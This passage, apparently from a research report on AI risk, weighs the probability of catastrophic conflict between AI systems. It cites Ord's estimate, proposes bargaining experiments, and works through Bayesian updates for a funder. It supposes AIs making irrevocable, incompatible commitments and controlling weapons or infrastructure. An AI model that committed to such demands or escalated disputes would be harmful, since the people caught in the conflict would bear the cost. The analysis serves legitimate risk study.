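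### Published probabilities

Very few published estimates address how likely catastrophic AI conflict is, and the main advocates of working on it don't offer a number backed by a method. CLR assumes the chance is high enough to warrant concern, and the rough judgements by 80,000 Hours and Baumann mentioned earlier don't include a probability for AI conflict.

The nearest well-known estimate is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. This is Ord's personal judgement, not the output of a model. If bargaining failures accounted for a tenth to a fifth of that risk, the chance of catastrophic conflict from this source would be 1% to 2%. The funder's switching point lies within that range, and Ord's estimate gives no reason to prefer one end over the other.

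### What would raise or lower the estimates

The most useful experiment would put AIs with different goals in a dispute where fighting leaves both sides worse off than settling. If capable models often committed to incompatible demands, our estimate of the chance of conflict should rise, especially if newer models did so as often as older ones. The estimate should fall if models waited to see the other side's commitments before making their own, or proposed safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without prompting.

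The chance of catastrophic conflict also depends on how AIs are deployed. It would rise if governments let AIs make irrevocable commitments before rivals could verify them. It would fall if competing companies or states developed inspections they all trusted. It would also fall if one actor became too powerful for anyone to fight, but this would increase the danger of tyranny.

To estimate how large a conflict could be, the funder should look at what AIs plan to do when bargaining fails and whether they control weapons or essential infrastructure. Records of small failures, such as losses from disputes between automated trading or purchasing systems, could eventually show whether the harm has a heavy tail. But the largest possible conflicts would still be far outside the range of the data, as they are for human wars.

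How much this evidence should change the funder's mind depends on her initial estimate of the chance of conflict. If she starts at 1%, a result only 1.4 times as likely in a world heading for conflict as in one that isn't would raise her estimate to about 1.4%, enough to put prevention first. To reach the same conclusion, a sceptic who starts at 0.01% would need evidence about 137 times as likely in a world heading for conflict, and no simulation so far has provided evidence nearly that strong.
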